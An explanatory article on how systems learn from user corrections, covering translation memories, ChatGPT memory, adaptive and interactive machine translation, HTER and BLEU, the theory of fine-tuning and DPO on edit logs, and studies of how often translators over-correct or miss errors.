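# Learning from user corrections: what happens when human edits become training data

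## What a user correction is and where a system can store it

People often correct machine translation, writing tools and chat assistants. They retype a wrong word, tell the assistant that it misunderstood, or press a thumbs-down button. A *correction* is any user action that marks an output as wrong or unwanted, and it often also supplies what the output should have been. Developers can use corrections to change what the system produces next. Correction has an especially long history in machine translation. In the late 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation were already planning for editors, who did not need to know Russian, to repair machine translations of Russian scientific papers (Koponen 2016, *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*).

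Suppose a German maintenance manual contains the sentence "Vor dem Öffnen des Gehäuses müssen Techniker die Pumpe vom Netz trennen", and a translation system turns it into "Before opening the housing, technicians must separate the pump from the net." The translator changes three words: "Before opening the casing, technicians must disconnect the pump from the mains." *Netz* can mean a net, a network or the mains supply, and the system used the wrong meaning. "Separate" is understandable, but it isn't the word an electrician would use. "Housing" is a correct translation, but this client's glossary has "casing".

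Those three changes often have no visible effect on the next sentence. Moslem (2024), in *Language Modelling Approaches to Adaptive Machine Translation*, reports hearing from several translators who fix a term and then find the same mistake further down the page. This happens because, in the usual workflow, the tool saves the approved translation but the model doesn't change until someone trains it on the saved material.

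### Four places a correction can go

The saved translation goes into a *translation memory*, a database that pairs source sentences with their approved translations. When a new sentence resembles a stored one, the tool shows the translator the old pair, so the pump sentence might come back when another page tells technicians to disconnect a fan. The correction is available as soon as the tool saves it, but only for sentences similar enough to the stored one. Because the correction reaches everyone who shares the memory, Moslem passes on the advice to keep a separate memory for each client or project, since the next manufacturer may well want "housing". Undoing the correction means editing or deleting one entry. *TranSmart* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also connects such a memory to the translation system itself, so that past translations can help it avoid similar mistakes.

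ChatGPT's saved memories are comparable to a translation memory. They are details that the user asks it to keep or that it saves without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can correct a memory by telling the assistant that it is wrong or, where the controls are available, by editing it directly. Deleting one takes more care than deleting an entry in a translation memory, because the saved memory and the chat it came from are separate records. To remove the information, a user has to delete both, along with any file or connected app that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" option makes the information less likely to come up in later answers but leaves the source in place.

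A stored correction affects a model's output only when a program gives it to the model. The usual way is through the *context*, the text that a language model receives with each request. Large language models can follow patterns in that text without changing their *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A translation tool can retrieve the pump sentence with its approved English version and put both before the next sentence to be translated, and the model may then use the same terminology. ChatGPT's memory works similarly. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* explains that relevant information from past conversations may go into new ones. A correction in the context can affect the next output, but it affects only the requests that include it.

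The context can also hold an interpretation of the edit. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model compares its draft with the user's edited version and writes a short description of the preference that would explain the difference, such as a liking for bullet points. The system stores the description with a numerical representation of the document the user was working on. When a new request arrives, it finds the most similar earlier documents, merges their descriptions into one and adds that to the prompt. Users can read and rewrite the description, so they can easily correct a bad inference if they check for one. For the pump sentence, the model might write "prefers British electrical terms" or "prefers formal verbs", and three changed words are little evidence for choosing between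 them.

Updating the weights is a more drastic step. In *online learning*, the system translates a sentence, receives the translator's corrected version and adjusts its weights towards that version before translating the next sentence. *Online Learning for Neural Machine Translation Post-editing* (2017) follows this cycle. The correction can take effect from the next sentence and, unlike an entry in a memory, can alter translations of sentences that look nothing like the original. This broad effect is useful but risky. A model that has become more likely to translate *Netz* as "mains" may do better on the next wiring diagram and worse on a brochure about fishing. Applying a correction to cases it does not fit is called *over-generalisation*.

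If the developer keeps separate weights for each user, the change is a *personal update* and doesn't affect other users. It is still hard to undo because there is no entry to delete. The developer has to either restore the weights from before the update, which also discards every later correction, or retrain without the unwanted example. Moslem describes a design that avoids this problem. The system retrieves a few similar translations from the memory, trains on them briefly, translates one sentence and then resets the weights to their original values, so the correction is kept only in the memory.

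Cost and safety are further obstacles. Gao and colleagues point out that training a separate large model for each of millions of users would quickly become very expensive, and that the results of a developer's pre-release safety tests may no longer hold after a model's weights change. Training only a small added component for each user reduces the expense, but the safety concern remains.

Finally, the developer can make a *shared update* by pooling corrections from many people and training the model they all use. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. A correction used this way has no effect until the developer trains and releases a new version. It can then change the output for every user, including those who would have objected to it. Opting out does not reverse the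 correction, because the opt-out covers only new conversations. OpenAI also says that if a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the whole conversation can be used for training. To reliably remove one correction from the shared weights, the developer would have to go back to a version that predates it and train again.

A correction can move through several of these places. The translation memory where a translator sees the pump sentence today may be used as training data next year. When "Improve the model for everyone" is on in a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI may use remembered information as well as chats for training. Deleting an entry from memory after that training doesn't change the model's weights.

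### What each form of correction leaves out

The translator of the pump sentence supplied a *full edit*, a finished text that can be compared with the machine's version. A full edit contains more information than any other form of correction about what the output should have been, but it doesn't include the reasons for the changes. The two sentences alone don't show that "net" was a mistake and "housing" was only another client's word. Professional translators make many changes like the one to "housing". In *Differentiating editing, post-editing, and revision*, Do Carmo and Moorkens list style guides, client terminology and consistency among the requirements that vary from project to project, and these need not appear in the text.

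In a *partial edit*, the user fixes part of the output and leaves the rest. If the translator had changed only "net", "separate" might have remained because it was good enough or because the translator never got to it. Some systems ask for partial edits. The one in *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation* (2019) asks the user to edit the words where the model's uncertainty is highest. This saves effort, but it doesn't direct the user to mistakes where the model's uncertainty is low.

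An *objection in words* can give the reason for a correction, which an edit lacks. "This is about electricity, not fishing" explains why "net" is wrong better than any replacement word could. But the objection does not include the corrected sentence, and it rarely makes clear whether it applies to this sentence, the whole manual, or everything the user translates.

A *rating* is quicker to give but provides much less information. A thumbs-down on the pump sentence would not show which word was wrong or what it should be, and a user annoyed by "housing" would press the same button as a user alarmed by "net".

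A system may also learn when a user leaves an answer unedited, although this is not strictly a correction. Gao and colleagues treat an unedited answer as one that needed no changes, and their program then records the preference it had used as suitable for that kind of document. That assumption will sometimes be right, but a user may also leave an answer alone because they did not read it, or because they gave up and wrote the document themselves.

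### Post-editing, adaptive and interactive translation

*Post-editing* means correcting a machine translation to produce the final text, called the *post-edit*. How much the translator should correct depends on the job. *Light post-editing* aims for a text that readers can understand and that has the right meaning, even if the grammar and style are imperfect. *Full post-editing* aims for the quality expected of a human translator. A light post-editor would have to change "net" in the pump sentence but could leave "separate" and "housing", so a system that learned from the result would receive "separate the pump from the mains" as approved English. The international standard for post-editing, ISO 18587, is under revision. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, explains that the new version keeps the two levels and lets the customer's specifications guide the choice between them. DIN (2026), the German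 standards body, opened a draft for public comment in September. Its title refers to "non-human translation output" instead of machine translation. The revisers favoured the new term because it also covers generative AI.

*Adaptive machine translation* uses a translator's post-edits to change the system's later output. After the translator corrects the pump sentence, an adaptive system should translate *Netz* as "mains" the next time it appears in the manual. Moslem describes the aim as making an error less likely to return. The term covers both systems that put past translations into the context and systems that update their weights.

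In *interactive machine translation*, the system proposes a new ending for a sentence each time the translator types or fixes part of it. Peris and Casacuberta (2018), in *NMT-Keras*, give an example with the English sentence "They are lost forever." The system offers "Ils sont perdus pour toujours." The user wants "à jamais", which means the same thing, and types only the "à". The system then completes the sentence as "Ils sont perdus à jamais", and the user accepts it. This correction has changed only one sentence, but an interactive system can also be adaptive. The online demonstration that Peris and Casacuberta built has a "Learn from sample" checkbox that lets the user choose whether the accepted translation also updates the model. In the framework described in *Two Demonstrations of the Machine Translation Applications to Historical Documents* (2021), any translation the user validates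 can be used for such an update.

### Counting the changes

HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate) is the common measure of how much a translator changed the machine output. It is the smallest number of changes needed to turn the output into its post-edit, divided by the number of words in the post-edit. Inserting, deleting or replacing one word counts as one change, and so does moving a run of words to another position. The post-edited pump sentence has twelve words and the translator replaced three, so its HTER is 3/12, or 25%.

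Studies calculate the measure differently, so their percentages are not automatically comparable. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006), which introduced the measure, counted punctuation marks as words. With its comma and full stop included, the pump sentence has fourteen words and scores 21%. The study also divided the number of edits by the average length of separately written reference translations, so that an annotator could not lower the score by padding the post-edit. Later studies such as *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) use the post-edit itself as the reference. The measure is still in use, and *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) calculates it for each abstract in its collection.

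HTER also doesn't measure how much work a correction took. Do Carmo and Moorkens stress that it counts the fewest edits that would turn one text into the other, whereas translators retype words, change their minds and go back. Koponen notes that it also leaves out time and mental effort. Changing a word after spending ten minutes finding out what the client calls a casing counts as one edit, and so does fixing a typo in a second. A low score doesn't prove that the machine translation was good, either. The light post-edit of the pump sentence, which replaces only "net", has an HTER of 8%, although it corrects the same machine output that scored 25%.

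Many studies also report BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed in *BLEU*. It scores a translation by the share of its word sequences, usually one to four words long, that also occur in one or more reference translations, and it penalizes translations that are too short. A higher score means the translation is closer to the reference. Papineni and colleagues meant it for averages over a whole collection of texts, and it can be harsh on a single sentence. In the pump example, nine of the machine's twelve words match the post-edit, but only one of its nine four-word sequences appears there.

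Neither score separates the three changes, although they ought to have different consequences. "Casing" belongs in one client's memory. "Mains" would help anyone who translates electrical manuals, but it would cause errors if the model used it for every *Netz*. "Disconnect" is better English in this sentence, but not necessarily the right word for every *trennen*. A person or program has to sort them, perhaps at an *approval gate*, a check that a correction must pass before it changes the system. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide which corrections should change what, for whom, and after what check.

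## What theory says an edit reveals

When the translator of the pump sentence saves the corrected version, the system can log the German sentence, its own draft and the final text. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, call these the context x, the output y and the edited text y′, and work out what a developer can infer from thousands of such records. The developer can use each record in three ways. The edited text can serve as a model answer for the system to imitate, or as evidence that the user prefers y′ to y. The developer can also ignore the wording and use only the size of the change, as a quantity to minimize.

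Misra and colleagues knew of no earlier theory about edits, but there was theory on a related problem. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) analyses a setting where the user returns an improved result that is usually not the best one, and the algorithm must still get close to the best. The newer work applies to language models and compares the three inferences.

### One edit, three training objectives

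A *policy* π is a model seen as a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y in context x. The *reference policy* π_ref is the policy that produced the logged drafts.

Treating the edited text as a model answer leads to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Training looks for the policy that makes the n edited texts as probable as possible:

maximise (1/n) Σ log π(y′|x)

An unedited draft counts too, with y′ equal to y. Half-finished edits are the obvious weakness, because a post-edit that fixes only "net" also teaches the model to keep "separate", which also needed fixing.

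Treating the edit as a preference avoids that mistake, because the record then shows only that "mains" beats "net" in this sentence. The usual training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which every output has a hidden reward r and a person prefers y′ to y with probability σ(r(y′) − r(y)). The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into one half. The developer wants a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from π_ref, and a number β sets the price of straying. That problem has an exact solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Rafailov and colleagues solve this for the reward and get r = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on x. The extra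 term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the policy can go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and no separate reward model is necessary:

maximise (1/n) Σ log σ( β log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] )

Training raises the probability of y′ relative to that of y. An unedited draft contributes nothing because the two terms are identical. The weakness is that training treats every edit as an improvement, so it favors "casing" over "housing" just as it favors "mains" over "net".

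For the cost inference, Misra and colleagues measure the edit distance between y and y′ and fit a function f that predicts it from the context and the draft. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to write drafts with a low predicted cost:

minimise the average of f(x,y) + β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Predictions are unreliable for drafts unlike the logged ones, so f is pessimistic and assigns each draft the highest cost given by any candidate function compatible with the logs. Computing this is impractical in general, and Misra and colleagues did not run the method. Like HTER, the cost does not depend on which words changed.

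### The balance equation

Proving anything about these objectives takes an assumption about how people edit. Let q(y′|x,y) be the probability that a user who sees y turns it into y′, and let c(x,y) be the average edit distance for draft y. The policy to aim for is the old model, reweighted away from drafts that users edit heavily:

π_opt(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(−c(x,y)/β)

Misra and colleagues then assume what they call the balance equation:

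q(y′|x,y) / q(y|x,y′) = π_opt(y′|x) / π_opt(y|x)

Suppose users who see y change it to y′ 40% of the time, and users who see y′ change it to y 10% of the time. Then y′ must be four times as probable as y under the target policy.

The Bradley–Terry model follows in a few steps (leaving out x, which is the same throughout). A record in which y′ beats y arises when the system shows y and the user changes it to y′, which has probability π_ref(y) · q(y′|y). The opposite record has probability π_ref(y′) · q(y|y′). Among all logged pairs of these two texts, the share that y′ wins is therefore

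π_ref(y) q(y′|y) / [ π_ref(y) q(y′|y) + π_ref(y′) q(y|y′) ]

By the balance equation, π_opt(y′) and π_opt(y) can replace the two editing probabilities. Writing out π_opt then puts the product π_ref(y) · π_ref(y′) into every term, where it cancels. What remains is

σ( (c(y) − c(y′)) / β )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with low edit cost as the reward. It gives a justification for using DPO on edits, which the original derivation does not. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference policy writes both answers and a person then picks one, but in an edit log the model writes only the draft, and the user writes the other text while looking at that draft.

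The second condition is that the user must have at least some fixed probability γ of arriving at the single best output from any draft. This is conceivable for a short sentence in a manual, but hard to take literally for an email, since hardly anyone will produce one particular text word for word.

### What the bounds guarantee

The theorems bound how far a trained policy falls short of π_opt, counting edit cost and the penalty for straying. Below, ε is the shortfall the developer will tolerate, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and |Π| is the number of policies training could choose from.

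For fine-tuning on edited texts, about log(|Π|/δ)/ε² edits are enough to bring the shortfall down to

ε + a constant × min( η·D, η̄·√D )

D is the average distance between π_ref and π_opt, from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no outputs in common. η is 1 − γ in the worst context, and η̄ is a kind of average of 1 − γ over contexts. More data shrinks ε but not the other term, because fine-tuning converges on the users' edited texts, and the balance equation guarantees only that those are closer to the target than the drafts were, by a factor of 1 − γ. If users habitually stop halfway, collecting more of their edits will not close the remaining gap.

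DPO has no such leftover term. It reaches a shortfall of ε with about C² · log(|Π|/δ) / (s²ε²) edits. (The theorem in the body of the paper has C, but the proof in the appendix gives C².) C measures coverage, or how much worse the policy's errors can be on its own outputs than on the logged pairs. If the new policy may differ sharply from the old one, the slope s of the function σ at extreme rewards becomes tiny, and the number of edits required becomes very large. So DPO tolerates half-finished edits, but it needs the logs to cover the relevant outputs and the balance equation to be true.

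The cost method does not need the balance equation. It requires about [log(|Π|/δ) + K²·d·log(|F|/δ)]/ε² edits, where |F| is the number of candidate cost functions and d measures how hard it is to tell them apart. K grows when the outputs that π_opt favours are rare in the logs. Misra and colleagues recommend this method when the cost function is simple, the old model occasionally produces good outputs, and fine-tuning and DPO both have poor bounds.

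### What happens with less tidy edits

All three objectives assume that the output depends only on the input x, but users know things that aren't in x. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 clinical encounters in which a program drafted a note and a clinician edited it. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that nothing in the model's input supports, perhaps a recent test result or something a patient said in the corridor. The clinician may be right to add this information, but a model trained to reproduce the edited note learns to add test results that aren't in its input.

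Jeong and colleagues tested this on hospital summaries, using semi-synthetic edits because real ones are not public. GPT-5.5 revised each draft to match what a real clinician had written for that patient, and three small models were fine-tuned on the results. All three came to resemble the clinicians' summaries more closely but became less faithful to the patient's records. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this loss of accuracy and kept much of the gain in resemblance. However, the filter used to find unsupported edits agreed with clinicians on only 78% of the edits checked for one of the models.

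Even when the edits are sound, fine-tuning on them can also make the rejected drafts more probable, presumably because a draft and its post-edit are so similar. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) found this in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* when they trained a language model on real post-edits. On English–Russian data, the drafts gained more probability than the post-edits did. The model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the draft in 59% of edited test pairs before fine-tuning and 57% afterwards, a difference within the margin of error. Fine-tuning followed by preference training raised the figure to as much as 68% and gave the best scores on automatic quality measures. Rafailov and colleagues recommend a similar order when the model that wrote the answers is unavailable. They fine-tune on the preferred answers before running DPO, so that the reference policy resembles the source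 of the data. This situation applied to Berger and colleagues, whose drafts came from other translation systems.

### Letting edit cost choose the policy

Since no single objective is always best, Misra and colleagues try two combinations. One adds the fine-tuning and DPO objectives together and trains a single policy on the sum. The other trains several policies separately and leaves the choice to a *bandit algorithm*, a procedure for choosing repeatedly among options whose value is unknown at the start. After trying each policy once, it answers every new request with the policy that has the lowest value of

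average edit cost so far − α·√(log t / N)

where t counts requests and N counts how often that policy has had a turn. The subtracted term favours policies with few trials, and α sets how strongly. The user edits the draft, the algorithm records the cost, and the averages shift. This allows the system to adjust if the people now using it edit differently from those in the logs, without any further training.

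Misra and colleagues ran their experiments on two writing tasks from Gao and colleagues, summaries and emails, in which a language model simulates a user with hidden preferences such as "bullet points" or "brief". A *strong* user edits for every preference, while a *weak* user edits for only a random few. Each training log held either 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, all from one kind of user. They tested on 200 new requests, always with the strong user. The table gives the average edit distance as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better.

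| Method | Summaries, strong-user logs | Summaries, weak-user logs | Emails, strong-user logs | Emails, weak-user logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Sum of both objectives | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choosing among the three | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

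The summary results support the bound for fine-tuning, which helped a great deal after thorough edits and hardly at all after partial ones. For emails, the difference is small enough to be chance. DPO did equally well on emails from either kind of log, which also fits the theory. But with strong-user summaries it did worse than no training at all, and the theory does not explain that. Part of the reason may be that DPO and the summed objective tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the repetitions.

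The bandit was not the best method in any of the four settings. It is supposed to guard against doing badly in any one of them, but its largest gap to the best method was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the summed objective, so the experiment shows almost no difference between the two on this measure. Testing with a second simulated user produced much the same ranking.

### Two equally good wordings

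A constructed example shows how much the balance equation matters. Suppose wordings A and B are equally good, and translators change whichever one they see to the other 30% of the time, out of habit or taste. The 30% is invented, but translators do make many such changes. Suppose also that the system happens to show A 95% of the time.

Suppose a translation system produces A for 950 of 1,000 sentences and B for the other 50. Translators change 30% of each, so 285 As become B and 15 Bs become A. B is the edited version in 285 of the 300 edited pairs, or 95%, only because the system produced A 95% of the time. A developer who looked only at the pairs would wrongly conclude that translators overwhelmingly prefer B.

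The final texts contain 665 unedited As and 15 that were edited from Bs, so fine-tuning on them moves A's share from 95% to 68%. If the new model then collects its own edits and the developer repeats the training, the share becomes 0.68 × 0.7 + 0.32 × 0.3, or 57%. Further rounds move the share towards 50%, each multiplying its distance from 50% by 0.4.

DPO reaches its optimum when the preference rate that the policy implies matches the rate in the logs. The odds in the logs are 19 to 1 for B, and the old model's odds were 1 to 19. Setting σ(β log[new odds / old odds]) equal to 0.95 gives

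new odds of B = (1/19) × 19^(1/β)

With β = 1, the system shows A and B equally often. With β = 0.5, it shows B 95% of the time. The new model's logs will then contain mostly changes from B to A, so the next round of training makes A the more common wording again.

| Share of A after each round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on final texts | 95% | 68% | 57% | 53% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
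| DPO, β = 0.5 | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Edit cost | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The cost method changes nothing, because both wordings lead to the same amount of editing. This is sensible, since translators will edit 30% of these sentences whatever the mix of wordings. Retraining would save them no work, and swapping the wordings would leave a client with inconsistent manuals.

The assumption that fails here is the balance equation. Translators make the two changes at equal rates, so the left side is 1. The right side is the ratio of B to A under π_opt. Since the costs are equal, π_opt is the old model, and the ratio is 5 to 95. The equation could hold here only if the old model had shown both wordings equally often. Misra and colleagues give an example of a user who satisfies the equation, but their calculation leaves π_ref out of π_opt, which amounts to assuming that the old model gave every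 output the same probability.

DPO with β = 1 still does something reasonable, because the old model's share cancels and the new odds equal the ratio of the two editing rates. The proofs cover this version, since they analyse a DPO objective without β. The experiments used the standard objective with β at 0.1 or 0.5. At 0.1, the formula puts the odds of B at 19 to the ninth power, or about 300 billion to one. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so it should not produce odds that extreme, but it pushes them in that direction. With repeated rounds, the swings die out if β is above 0.5 and grow if it is below. Misra and colleagues trained each policy only once, so their experiments could not have revealed any of this.

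### Unread text and the pull of the draft

Every translator in the constructed case reads the sentence, but in a real log some unedited drafts may never have been read. Berger and colleagues trained on data in which 56.7% of the English–Russian segments were unedited, compared with 6.4% of the English–German ones.

The three objectives handle unread text differently. Suppose a mistake appears in 90% of drafts, everyone who reads it fixes it, and half of the drafts go unread. The mistake survives in 45% of the final texts, and fine-tuning teaches the model to make it 45% of the time. DPO is less affected because it ignores unedited drafts. If people are equally likely to read any draft, the two editing rates in the balance equation shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. The ratio can change if reading depends on the draft, for example if people check clumsy text closely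 and accept smooth text without checking it. Edit cost is the most vulnerable objective because an unread draft has an edit cost of zero, so a bandit algorithm could come to favour a policy whose drafts are too long for anyone to check. The simulated users read every draft, so the experiments don't test these effects.

A different problem arises when the user reads the draft, because the edited text then stays close to it. One step in the proof of the DPO bound treats the edited text in the logged pairs as a fresh draw from π_opt, which under the balance equation is true only if the user ignores the draft. Restating the coverage condition in terms of the pairs users actually produce would repair the proof, but C could then be much larger, because those pairs often differ by only a few words.

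*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) measured how close post-edits stay to the original draft at Amazon. The available post-edits corrected an older translation system, but the model to be trained was newer and stronger. Of about 24,000 English–Hindi post-edits, 55.3% were closer to the old system's draft than to the new model's translation, and 23.7% were closer to the new model's. The comparison included no translations written from scratch, so it doesn't show how much of this closeness comes from the draft's influence and how much from Amazon's translators writing like the old system anyway. The post-edits were poor training data for the new model. Fine-tuning on them raised the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4 points, which is no real change.

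Dhaipule and colleagues' own method tends to make both the draft and the post-edit less probable, the draft more so, rather than imitating the post-edit. A penalty keeps the new model's own translation from losing probability, and another term limits how far each word choice can shift. The pass rate rose by 14.9 points as judged by a language model, and by 13.8 as judged by professional translators on a smaller set, although accuracy on its own got slightly worse. When they scored the same systems with BLEU against the post-edits, the order was reversed. Plain fine-tuning gained 8.4 points over the untrained model, and the method that the translators had found better came last.

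## How good translators' edits are and how often they disagree

Some of the three changes to the pump sentence were more necessary than others. In *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) also judged the necessity of real post-edits one change at a time. Five translation students had all edited the same Finnish machine translation of a BBC page about how readers can send in material.

The page had 27 segments, the units (usually sentences) into which translation tools divide a text. The students were to post-edit lightly, changing the structure of a sentence only if its meaning was wrong or unclear. Koponen and Salmi then judged whether the edit to each changed word was correct and whether it was necessary. An edit was *correct* if the result matched the meaning of the English and followed the rules of Finnish grammar and spelling. It was *necessary* if the sentence would otherwise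 have been incomprehensible, ungrammatical or inaccurate.

The students edited 679 words, and 620 (91%) of those edits were correct. But 235 of the correct edits, just over a third of all edits, were unnecessary. Another 36 edits made acceptable wording wrong, so about 40% of all edits were *over-correction*, meaning changes to text that was already acceptable. The students also missed 36 words that needed correcting.

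The kind of edit was a fairly good clue to whether it was necessary. Finnish word order is relatively free, and 80% of the changes to it were unnecessary, as were 70% of the deletions. Most of these deletions removed subject pronouns, which are optional in Finnish, but one deletion in ten removed information that the sentence needed. 84% of insertions were necessary, as were 70% of changes to a word's form and 67% of replacements with a different word. A developer could use such figures to give some edits less weight in training, but would need separate figures for each language, because moving a word in an English sentence is much more likely to change the meaning than in a Finnish one.

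Some of the 40% comes from the standard Koponen and Salmi applied. The machine had translated one English word in two ways, as *tuotanto* ("production") and *julkaisu* ("publication"). Both were acceptable, so a student's change to make them match counted as unnecessary. In full post-editing, consistency would have mattered more, and the same change might well have counted as necessary.

The five students also differed in how much they changed, with HTER scores from 26% to 50%. The student who edited least had the highest share of edits that were both correct and necessary, but also accounted for more than half of the missed corrections. The student who edited most made the most edits that were both needless and wrong. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because this was a pilot with one short text, no dictionaries, and output from three 2016 systems, two of them older types than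 the neural systems now standard.

### More experienced translators

De Almeida (2013), in *Translating the post-editor*, recorded a larger group of 18 translators as they edited about 1,000 words of software documentation. Eight worked in French and ten in Brazilian Portuguese. De Almeida classed a change as essential if the sentence would have been ungrammatical or inaccurate without it, and as a *preferential edit* if the sentence was already grammatical, intelligible and accurate. De Almeida also counted the essential changes that translators missed and the errors they introduced.

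Of the items de Almeida recorded, preferential edits made up 25% for French and 16% for Portuguese. Missed changes accounted for 11% and 15%, and new errors for around 5% in both languages. The items include corrections that no one made, so these shares understate how common preferential edits and missed corrections were. A recalculation from the totals shows that about 22% of the edits made were preferential, and that translators missed about 18% of the necessary corrections. De Almeida classified the items alone, in three passes at least a month apart, and two other professionals checked about 5% of the segments.

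A developer may not be able to judge whose edits to trust by the translator's experience alone. Guerberof Arenas, in *The Role of Professional Experience in Post-Editing*, describes two small experiments from 2010 that suggest experienced translators correct too much and beginners too little. In a pilot by de Almeida and O'Brien with six professionals, the most experienced translators were the fastest but also made more preferential changes. Depraetere found that ten trainees rarely rephrased text whose meaning was clear, but left errors that their instructions told them to correct.

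De Almeida's later and larger experiment, however, showed no clear relationship between years of experience and post-editing performance. Among the faster participants, a Portuguese translator with 16 years of experience made nine preferential changes, and a French translator with four years made 95. Knowing the material may help more than experience. In de Almeida's first pilot, the translators had already spent about two weeks on the project from which the text came, and they introduced no errors, although preferential changes still came to 29% of the items.

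### What happens when the draft reads well

The machine translations in these experiments often contained obvious mistakes. Today's drafts are much more fluent, which affects what people change and what they overlook. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, had GPT-5 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice. One prompt asked only for a translation. The other asked for varied, natural French without phrases copied from English. Twelve master's students then did a full post-edit, six on each version.

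Two experienced translators marked 31 errors in the plain version and 24 in the idiomatic one. Students working on the plain version left 49% of the errors untouched and fully corrected 31%. With the idiomatic version, they left 71% untouched and corrected only about 15%. One error in the idiomatic version was the omission of "European". The editorial said that a war had horrified "European populations", but the French said only that it had shocked public opinion. Three of the six students did not put the word back.

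The students also made fewer edits to the idiomatic version, averaging about 21 each, compared with about 36 on the plain version. These averages exclude missed errors, which the published counts include as a type of edit. About 73% of the edits to the idiomatic version changed text in which the annotators had marked no error, compared with about 55% for the plain version. Some of these changes improved the text, but others damaged it.

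| | Editors | Edits to acceptable text | Necessary corrections missed | Edits that added an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koponen and Salmi | 5 students | 40% | 8% | 5% |
| de Almeida | 18 translators | 22% | 18% | 6% |
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires, plain draft | 6 students | 54–56% | 47–51% | 14–17% |
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires, idiomatic draft | 6 students | 72–74% | 70–72% | 15–16% |

These percentages come from the published counts, and the ranges show the two annotators' results. The rows use different units and standards, so the differences between them are only suggestive. Koponen and Salmi asked for light post-editing and ignored style, whereas the students with the editorial had to produce polished French, which leaves more room for error. The comparison between the two French drafts is fairer, but it includes only six students per draft, and those who received the idiomatic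 version may have been less careful.

Even the two annotators disagreed about which edits were unnecessary, meaning those that made the text neither better nor worse. One counted 46 in the idiomatic group and 37 in the plain group, while the other counted 31 and 57. A developer who hired one of them to filter training data would have reached opposite conclusions about which group had more unnecessary edits, depending on which annotator they chose.

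Professionals also make fewer changes when the draft is better. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, gave 15 professional translators English documents with Czech drafts from 13 machine translation systems. They compared each draft with the translator's edited version using ChrF, a measure of shared character sequences that gives identical texts a score of 1. Drafts from the weakest system scored 0.65, and those from the best 0.80.

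The translators also edited translations by people, which were mixed in with the machine drafts and not labelled, and the score for these was 0.90. By this measure, they changed the human translations about half as much as the best machine drafts. Some of those edits presumably corrected real faults, because reviewers later found errors in the human translations as well. But the result suggests that translators would still make edits even if a system translated as well as a person, so a developer can't treat every remaining edit as a sign that the system needs to improve.

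The amount of editing also depended on what people thought their task was. In a second round, 17 reviewers received mostly post-edited text and were told to correct only true errors, not personal preferences. Zouhar and colleagues slipped in some raw output from one of the best systems. The reviewers changed less of it than the post-editors had changed in the same system's drafts, with a score of 0.92 after review compared with 0.80 after post-editing. Many of the post-editors' additional changes must have been useful, because when the reviewers graded errors from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical), the raw output averaged 0.83 per sentence and the post-edited version 0.28. The reviewers left a lot of the raw text as it was despite finding more wrong with it.

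Fewer edits did not reliably mean less work or a better result. Zouhar and colleagues found no clear link across all the systems between a system's BLEU score and either the time translators spent per word or the quality of the final text. Among the eight best systems, each extra BLEU point was associated with about half a second less per word, but across all the systems, higher scores were associated with slightly more time. Only one translator edited each version of each document, so a system's results also depend on which translators edited its drafts.

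### Several professionals, one text

A better way to measure disagreement is to have several people edit the same draft. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *QE4PE* with 42 professional translators, while testing whether highlighting words that may be wrong helps. The translators edited biomedical abstracts and social media posts that had been machine-translated from English into Italian and Dutch.

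First, three translators per language edited everything separately, without highlights. The passages that at least two of the three changed covered 15% of the Italian text and 20% of the Dutch. Sarti and colleagues do not report how much text only one translator changed, so these figures don't give a rate of agreement. When they measured how well one translator's edits predicted the shared passages, the average score was 0.53 for Italian and 0.55 for Dutch, where 1 is perfect, even though each translator had helped to determine which passages were shared.

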